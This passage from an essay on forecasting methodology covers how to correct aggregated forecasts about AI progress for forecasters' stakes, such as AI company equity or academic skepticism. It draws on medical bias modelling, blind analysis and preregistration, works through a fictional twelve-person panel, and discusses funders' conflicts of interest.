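On these figures, bias moved a typical untrained forecast from about 15% to 28%, or roughly 0.8 in log-odds. That is about four times the shift that the laboratory experiments suggest a stake causes, yet most of these volunteers presumably had nothing to gain from the answers. An aggregator who attributed all of an AI panel's bias to the shares its members own could therefore be badly wrong.

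To study stakes, a researcher would fit the model to two groups of forecasters, one with a stake and one without. The stake would show up as a difference in bias, while inside knowledge would show up as a difference in information. The model allows for both at once, which a comparison of average forecasts can't do.

The method needs far more resolved questions than AI forecasting has had so far. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error of the estimates was always below 0.14 on the model's scale and usually well below 0.05. The tournament comparisons used 87 to 191 questions. The model also assumes that questions are independent, which was roughly true of a tournament that covered both bond yields and the Syrian civil war. Questions about AI benchmarks are correlated, and Calleo shows that adding correlated questions of the same kind eventually stops providing new information.

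The three parts are model estimates, and their sum doesn't exactly match the observed improvement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the two differed by one to two percentage points of the original Brier score. That gap doesn't matter for a large bias but could for a small one.

In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, as the first section's model would predict. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information.

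### Bias modelling in medicine

When too few questions have resolved, informed people can estimate the bias by judgment. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues did this in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009) for studies of anti-D injections. Doctors give these to pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood to stop them from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. British health authorities had found 11 relevant studies but relied mainly on two, because the others were poorly designed or had tested different doses or populations. Turner and colleagues instead combined eight studies, only one of them a randomized trial.

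They first defined the question they wanted to answer and described an ideal version of each study. They then compared each real study with its ideal version to identify internal biases, such as a comparison group from an earlier decade, and compared the ideal version with the question to identify external biases, such as a different dose.

Four assessors then judged each bias separately. For most biases, they asked what apparent effect it could produce if the treatment did nothing, and marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as not. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range gives the expected bias and half its width gives the standard deviation. The adjustment is then

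corrected estimate = original estimate − sum of expected biases

corrected variance = original variance + sum of bias variances

The method treats some biases differently because they grow with the size of the treatment effect. For example, a higher dose exaggerates a real effect but can't create one.

Before the adjustment, the eight studies together suggested that injections multiplied the odds of developing antibodies by 0.28, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.46. The adjustment hardly changed the estimate, which became 0.25, but it widened the range to 0.11 to 0.56 and almost tripled the variance. The four assessors' separate judgments gave estimates from 0.25 to 0.31, so the result didn't depend much on who made them. However, all four assessors co-wrote the paper, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

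An AI panel could use the same procedure. An assessor would read a line in the register of stakes and ask how far that stake alone might move a forecast. Suppose the assessor marks a range from 0 to 0.4, which gives an expected bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a group of shareholders averages 30% with a standard error of 0.1, the correction has this effect:

| | Estimate | Standard error in log-odds | 95% range |
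|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 30% | 0.10 | 26% to 34% |
| After correction | 26% | 0.22 | 19% to 35% |

Assessors should mark their ranges before they see the forecasts, as with the expected signs in the register. They don't all need the same expertise. *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, a later analysis, used four assessors, mostly statisticians, to judge internal biases and four others who knew the treatment well to judge external ones. For AI, people who study conflicts of interest could judge the stakes, and AI researchers could judge how relevant each forecaster's knowledge is.

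Turner and colleagues estimate that each study took assessors about two hours, including preparation, plus at least three hours for the person who filled in the checklist. At that pace, assessors would have to judge each type of stake instead of each person on a panel with hundreds of members.

The method gives less weight to estimates with a large variance, so a wide enough range effectively excludes an estimate. *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, which used the method to combine studies of diet and body fat, gives the example of an assessor who thinks a study of adults is irrelevant to children and so would mark a very wide range.

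### False precision

Turner and colleagues warn that biases are probably correlated across studies, which their method ignores. Correlation matters more on an AI panel, where dozens of people may hold the same kind of stake. Suppose 20 shareholders each have a bias with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the biases were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.2/√20, or about 0.04. But the aggregator is mainly unsure how strongly owning shares affects people in general, and an error in that estimate would apply to all 20. The range for the group's average should therefore reflect the full 0.2.

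Another way to reduce this problem is to let opposite biases cancel, which requires less knowledge of their size. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) proves that when some people lean up and others down, some set of positive weights always removes the combined bias. If company staff lean up by 0.3 and skeptics lean down by 0.1, the aggregator can give staff a quarter of the weight and skeptics three quarters. These weights still work if both biases are twice as large, because only the ratio matters. The remaining error depends on how far the true biases depart from the measured proportions. However, the group with the smaller bias gets most of the weight, even if it knows less.

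### Correcting the same bias twice

Some forecasters know they have a stake and adjust for it. Suppose an employee's initial estimate is 30%, and owning equity has raised it by 0.2 in log-odds, so the undistorted estimate is 26%. The employee worries about bias, subtracts 0.4 to be safe, and reports 22%. An aggregator who then subtracts another 0.2 gets 19%, which is further from 26%.

This possibility limits the BIN model too. Satopää and colleagues show that if forecasters know their own bias and noise and correct for them perfectly, nobody can recover the original amounts from their forecasts. They therefore assume that forecasters are unaware of any bias left in their answers. They think this is more plausible when forecasters are scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives them a reason to remove any bias they notice.

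Estimating β from the panel's own resolved forecasts largely avoids correcting twice for the same bias, because it measures the bias that remains after panelists have corrected themselves. An estimate from laboratory experiments or other fields doesn't avoid this problem, because AI forecasters may be more careful, or more anxious to appear careful, than the people in those studies. The aggregator can ask panelists whether they adjusted for their own interests and by how much. Some will misjudge the adjustment, but a panelist who reports forecasts from before and after it, such as 30% and 22%, gives the aggregator a rough estimate of its size.

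Aggregators can also correct for a bias twice if averaging the forecasts already cancels it. Suppose half of a panel's weight belongs to shareholders whose forecasts are biased upward by 0.2, and half to skeptics whose forecasts are biased downward by 0.2. The biases cancel in the average, so subtracting 0.2 from the shareholders' forecasts alone would make the aggregate 0.1 too low.

### Forecasters who expect a discount

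A correction can also change what people report. In the coin-jar experiment that Cain describes, advisers' exaggeration roughly doubled when they had to disclose their conflict of interest, possibly in part because they expected estimators to discount the advice.

Suppose an executive wants a published figure of 40%, and the aggregator subtracts 0.2 from the log-odds of executives' forecasts. The executive can report 45%, which the correction will bring back to 40%. If the aggregator notices and subtracts 0.4 next time, the executive can report 50%. These corrections also distort honest executives' forecasts. An executive who sincerely says 30% is corrected to 26% in the first round and 22% in the second, and soon has a reason to exaggerate as well.

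This can happen only if forecasters know roughly how large the correction will be and care about the published figure. Most anonymous panelists on a large survey have little reason to try. The aggregator can choose the correction before collecting forecasts, deposit it with a third party and reveal it only after everyone has answered. In a repeated survey, panelists will eventually learn the correction anyway, so paying them for accuracy on short-range questions is a better defense.

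*Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, suggests a different rule for a decision-maker who has to accept or reject a proposal. Many people each hold a small piece of evidence that nobody else can check, and all of them favor acceptance more than the decision-maker does. When the group is very large, the best rule is to accept if the total evidence is moderately favorable, but to reject if it is unfavorable or extremely favorable. This deters exaggeration because anyone who exaggerates risks pushing a strong case over the upper limit, but it also means sometimes rejecting the best proposals. The rule might suit a funder who has to say yes or no, but an aggregator who publishes probabilities can't deliberately give a wrong answer whenever the evidence is strongest.

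Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, assume that some experts are truthful while others may report anything. They find the best rules for yes-or-no reports when the share of dishonest experts is below a limit. For more general kinds of report, which would include probabilities, their results are mostly negative.

*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models experts who give yes-or-no answers under their own names and want a reputation for ability. In the model, publishing an expert's conflict of interest leads readers to discount an answer that suits the expert's interests, but also to excuse it if it turns out to be wrong. This weakens the expert's reason to follow evidence that goes against those interests.

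Lukyanov and Salakhov compare this policy with keeping all conflicts secret and with publishing only how many experts lean each way. They examine how quickly the reputational reward for following the evidence grows as more experts begin to do so, starting from a panel where almost everyone is following their own interests. In a large panel, the reward grows four times as fast under secrecy as under naming, and five times as fast under counts as under naming. Counts do better than secrecy only if the panel has at least ten members. If the experts' answers stay the same, readers learn as much about the question from the counts as they would from a full list of names.

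An aggregator could follow this design by collecting sealed forecasts, keeping the register private, and publishing the number of panelists with each type of stake and one correction for each group. The design wouldn't hide stakes that are already public, such as a job at OpenAI, but it could protect details of shareholdings and grants. The main results also assume that readers eventually learn the right answer. If they never do, the counts still give experts some incentive to follow the evidence, but Lukyanov and Salakhov prove this only for small departures from the case where everyone follows their own interests.

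## A worked example, from raw forecasts to a published range

In this fictional example, an institute asks a panel of twelve people how likely AI is to reach a certain milestone by the end of 2030. Four work at AI companies and own equity in them, four are academics, and four are superforecasters.

| Group | Forecasts | Average in log-odds | Average as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 70%, 60%, 80%, 65% | +0.81 | 69% |
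| Academics | 30%, 40%, 25%, 35% | −0.74 | 32% |
| Superforecasters | 35%, 45%, 30%, 40% | −0.52 | 37% |
| All twelve | | −0.15 | 46% |

The median of the twelve forecasts is 40%, six points away from the mean. The gap between staff and everyone else is far larger than the differences Murphy and colleagues found on a real panel, which makes the effect of each step easier to see.

### Correcting for the staff's equity

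In the register of stakes, the staff have a plus for their equity. The institute estimates the effect at 0.19 in log-odds, a figure derived in the previous section by combining a starting estimate with evidence from resolved questions. Subtracting 0.19 lowers the four staff forecasts to 66%, 55%, 77% and 61%. Because staff are a third of the panel, the aggregate falls by a third of 0.19, from −0.15 to −0.21, a probability of 45%.

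| Treatment of the staff | Aggregate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 46% |
| Subtract 0.19 | 45% |
| Subtract 0.4 | 43% |
| Subtract 1.44, the whole gap between staff and the rest | 35% |
| Exclude the staff | 35% |
| Believe only the staff | 69% |

The median stays at 40% after either of the two smaller corrections because even with 0.4 subtracted, the lowest staff forecast is 50%, still above the median.

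Subtracting the whole gap moves the staff's average to match the other eight people's average, so the result is the same as excluding the staff, even though their forecasts appear to be included. This would be right only if equity had more than seven times the estimated effect and the staff had learned nothing useful from working with unreleased models.

### Giving the academics a stake as well

Now suppose all four academics are known for skepticism about AI. Their sign in the register is minus, so the correction raises their forecasts. The institute has no separate evidence about the size of this effect, so it starts with the same 0.19.

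| Subtracted from staff | Added to academics | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 48% |
| 0.19 | 0.19 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 45% |
| 0.19 | 0.4 | 48% |

The groups are the same size, so equal corrections cancel and the aggregate returns to 46%. An institute that corrects only for financial stakes will publish 45%, and one that corrects only for reputational stakes will publish 48%.

This choice matters much more when forecasters are excluded. Leaving out only the staff gives 35%, only the academics 54%, and both groups 37%. An institute that is unsure which groups have a serious stake therefore risks less by correcting their forecasts than by excluding them.

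### Which assumption matters most

In a sensitivity analysis, the aggregator changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result. The table starts from 45%, the result of subtracting 0.19 from the staff's forecasts.

| Assumption | Values tried | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of equity on staff | −0.13 to 0.52 | 47% to 42% |
| Effect of reputation on academics | 0 to −0.4 | 45% to 48% |
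| Method of combining | Median or mean | 40% or 45% |
| Staff's share of the weight | One sixth to one half | 40% to 50% |

The first row uses the 95% range for the equity effect from the previous section. In the last row, staff would get half the weight if the institute gave equal weight to people with a stake and people without one. The aggregate would be 35% if staff got no weight and 65% if they got all of it.

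The weight given to the staff's forecasts matters most, and it depends on how much more the staff know than the other forecasters. More precise research on equity would hardly help this institute, which would do better to recruit a few of the outside evaluators recommended in the previous section and see whether their forecasts are closer to the staff's or to the academics'.

Karger and colleagues found in their survey of AI's economic effects that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve mattered less, so settling the date of AGI would leave most of the dispute about growth unresolved.

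The institute also needs a range. The twelve forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.78 in log-odds. If the forecasters err independently, the standard error of the average is 0.78/√12, or about 0.23. The uncertainty about the equity effect (a standard deviation of 0.17) applies to only a third of the panel and adds very little. The 95% range around the corrected figure is then 34% to 56%.

If the forecasters' errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the twelve count as only about 2.8 independent forecasters, and the range widens to 24–67%. The institute should publish this wider range, though it still leaves out any error that all twelve share.

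### Fixing the rules before seeing the forecasts

An institute that chooses its method after seeing the forecasts could publish any figure from 35% to 54% and give a respectable reason for it. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) shows how much the choice of method can change a result. Twenty-nine research teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to send off players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from dark-skinned players being slightly less likely to be sent off to their being much more likely.

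The institute should therefore preregister its rules by depositing a dated copy before the survey opens. The rules should cover the stake groups, the direction and size of each correction, the method of combining forecasts and the reasons for dropping an answer. Dropping answers can matter more than the correction. If the institute drops the 80% answer on the assumption that the person misread the question, the uncorrected aggregate falls from 46% to 43%, about twice the effect of subtracting 0.19.

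Physicists once made this mistake with a particle called the A2 meson. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010) describes how researchers reported that a peak in their data was split in two, after they had discarded runs of the experiment in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complicated that they could always find something wrong with those runs. An aggregator can just as easily find a flaw in the reasoning of a panelist whose forecast is inconvenient.

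Setting the rules early doesn't make them fair. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out that researchers' biases can shape the plan itself, including which results they will count as support. An institute that distrusts AI companies could preregister a correction of 0.4 for their staff and none for academics. Readers could at least see that choice and any later change.

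### Hiding the names and the result

Even good rules leave some decisions open, and the person making them should not know whose forecasts they are handling or what the final figure will be. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that more sciences should adopt this approach, called blind analysis. In the early 1980s, according to Oser, William Fairbank's group reported finding particles with a third of an electron's charge. Another physicist, Luis Alvarez, suggested that the group add unknown random numbers to its measurements and subtract them only after finishing the analysis. When the group tried this on new data, the effect disappeared.

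A forecasting institute can do the same in log-odds. A colleague replaces the names with codes and adds a secret number, say 0.9, to the log-odds of every forecast. The analyst then sees an uncorrected aggregate of 68% and a corrected one of 67%. Once the analyst has finished, the colleague subtracts 0.9 from the corrected log-odds, which gives 45%. This works because averaging and correcting in log-odds leave the secret number unchanged. It would fail with an ordinary average of probabilities.

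The analyst will still know that a larger correction for staff lowers the aggregate. Oser warns that blinding can go wrong when analysts know the direction of a shift but not its size, so the institute should fix the size of each correction in the rules. It can also label the groups A, B and C and have a program apply the corrections, so that the analyst can't identify the groups from their labels.

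If the figure turns out to contain a mistake, Oser recommends publishing both the blind and corrected results, explaining the error, and stating that the corrected result is no longer blind.

Blinding works better against unconscious bias than against self-interest. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (2020) used theory and simulations to study analysts who could not see the outcomes in their data. In many settings, they could introduce bias of the same order of magnitude as analysts who could see everything, but apparently only if they were malicious or self-interested. An institute with a stake in the answer therefore needs outside checks as well as blinding.

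### Who pays the people who aggregate forecasts

One funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), supports much of the work on AI forecasting. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000, filed under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", to create a panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records another $10,080,000 over three years for the institute that runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's report names a second donor, Craig Falls. Open Philanthropy also funded the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's survey.

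It is hard to tell in which direction Coefficient Giving's stake would bias its forecasts. It has funded work on AI risk for about a decade, so early and dangerous AI would vindicate its judgment. But Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organization is also expected to become a main channel for donations from newly rich AI company staff. Those donors would have less to give if fear of catastrophe hurt their companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

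Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Transformer discloses in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. In the register, the funder would get a plus for arrival and a question mark for catastrophe.

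Neither survey's results lean toward early arrival or dramatic effects. The longitudinal panel expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, and the economic survey's median growth forecast of 2.5% a year was only modestly above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. This is some evidence that the funder's money didn't slant the answers, but it can't show whether the money influenced which questions the researchers asked or which projects went ahead.

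Epoch AI, the institute whose former staff founded Mechanize, discloses more than most. Its *Our funding* lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, or about 96% of the donations for which it gives amounts. Those grants include $22.7 million in October 2026. *Our funding* also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and investment firms, and a donation from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an AI investment fund.

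Epoch AI also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it gives Epoch AI, which publishes AI forecasts, a financial stake in rapid progress. The disclosure does not include the amount invested.

Funders can also affect the questions that forecasters answer. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it did not at first explain OpenAI's access to the data or ownership of it when announcing their partnership on this mathematics test. It has promised to disclose such terms from the start in future. Members of the longitudinal panel forecast scores on the same test, and the median expert expects 75% by 2030.

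Other groups have different policies. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo directs, lists its main funders as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor", whom it does not identify. Its page shows no staff shareholdings. An aggregator's disclosure should name its large donors and give the staff's AI holdings in bands, as the register does for panelists.

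### Letting outsiders repeat the analysis

A recent dispute shows what outside reanalysis can do. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 1,253 estimates from 71 teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for welfare programs. The teams had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favor of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it, mainly because the two groups chose different statistical models.

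Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but traced the result to a coding error. The way Borjas and Breznau classified academic disciplines effectively removed 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the critics ran 84 versions of the analysis and that the effect was significant only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism and noted that they had already acknowledged their small sample.

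The critics have the better case, since a real effect should appear in more than three of 84 reasonable analyses. But there were too few teams to rule out a smaller effect, so the study gives little help in deciding how much an aggregator's own views distort a forecast. Outsiders could dispute the finding only because they were able to rerun the analysis.

After outside readers objected to how the longitudinal panel's first report described its "rapid progress" figure, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording.

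For the fictional panel, the institute should release the coded forecasts, each person's stake group and the program that applies the corrections. With only four people in a group, colleagues might recognize someone's answer, so the institute could instead give the data to a few outside analysts under a confidentiality agreement. At least one analyst should have an opposing stake, since Oser notes that a second team may stop looking for errors once it gets the same answer as the first.

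### What to publish

The corrected figure should appear next to the uncorrected one, in the same table and the same type size. For the fictional panel, the summary might look like this.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected aggregate | 46% (median 40%) |
| Corrected aggregate | 45%, with a 95% range of 24% to 67% |
| Group averages | Staff 69%, academics 32%, superforecasters 37% |
| Correction | 0.19 subtracted from the log-odds of staff with equity |
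| Assumption that matters most | The staff's share of the weight, which moves the result from 40% to 50% |
| Changes after seeing the forecasts | None |
| Aggregator's stakes | Funders, staff holdings in bands, and the aggregator's own forecast from before the survey |

The group averages may be the most useful row, because a reader who trusts company staff more than the institute does can use them to calculate a different aggregate. That would be impossible with only a single corrected figure.

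For questions about quantities, such as a benchmark score, the institute should also ask each panelist for a range and combine the full ranges. Murphy and colleagues asked panelists for both a range and a best guess, and found that differences between panelists explained 51% of the total variation in forecasts. The other 49% was each panelist's own uncertainty, so publishing only the spread of best guesses would hide about half of the uncertainty.

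### Signs that a correction has gone wrong

The clearest sign that an aggregator's own views are biasing the result is that every adjustment moves the aggregate toward what they already believed. Suppose an aggregator writes down 30% before the survey, then subtracts 0.4 instead of 0.19 from the staff's forecasts, decides that the academics need no correction, and drops the answer of 80% as a misreading of the question. Each choice is defensible, and together they give an aggregate of 40%. Someone else could have subtracted 0.19, corrected the academics by the same amount and kept all twelve answers, which would give 46%.

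If each choice were equally likely to go either way, all three would move the result toward the aggregator's view one time in eight. This pattern proves little in one survey, but it would be hard to explain as luck if it appeared in several. The aggregator's view might also be correct. Either way, the remedy is to have someone who expects a different answer make the choices.

A correction that makes the groups agree is also suspect. Subtracting the whole gap of 1.44 from the staff's forecasts narrows the range that assumes independent errors from 36–57% to 31–39%. This makes the panel seem much more certain, although its members have no new information. Subtracting more would put the staff's forecasts below everyone else's, which would imply that, apart from the effect of equity, working at an AI company makes people expect less progress.

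Aggregators should also notice when they stop checking. Oser recounts that in 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of iron and got 1.02, close to their theory's prediction of 1. The correct value is about 2. They knew about several possible sources of error but believed they had them under control once the result matched the theory. Oser advises listing every check one would make after an absurd result, and making all of them before seeing the answer.

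The best test of the correction is how the forecasts score once questions resolve. If the corrected forecasts keep scoring worse than the uncorrected ones, the institute should reduce or drop the correction, even if the stakes listed in the register seem to justify it.
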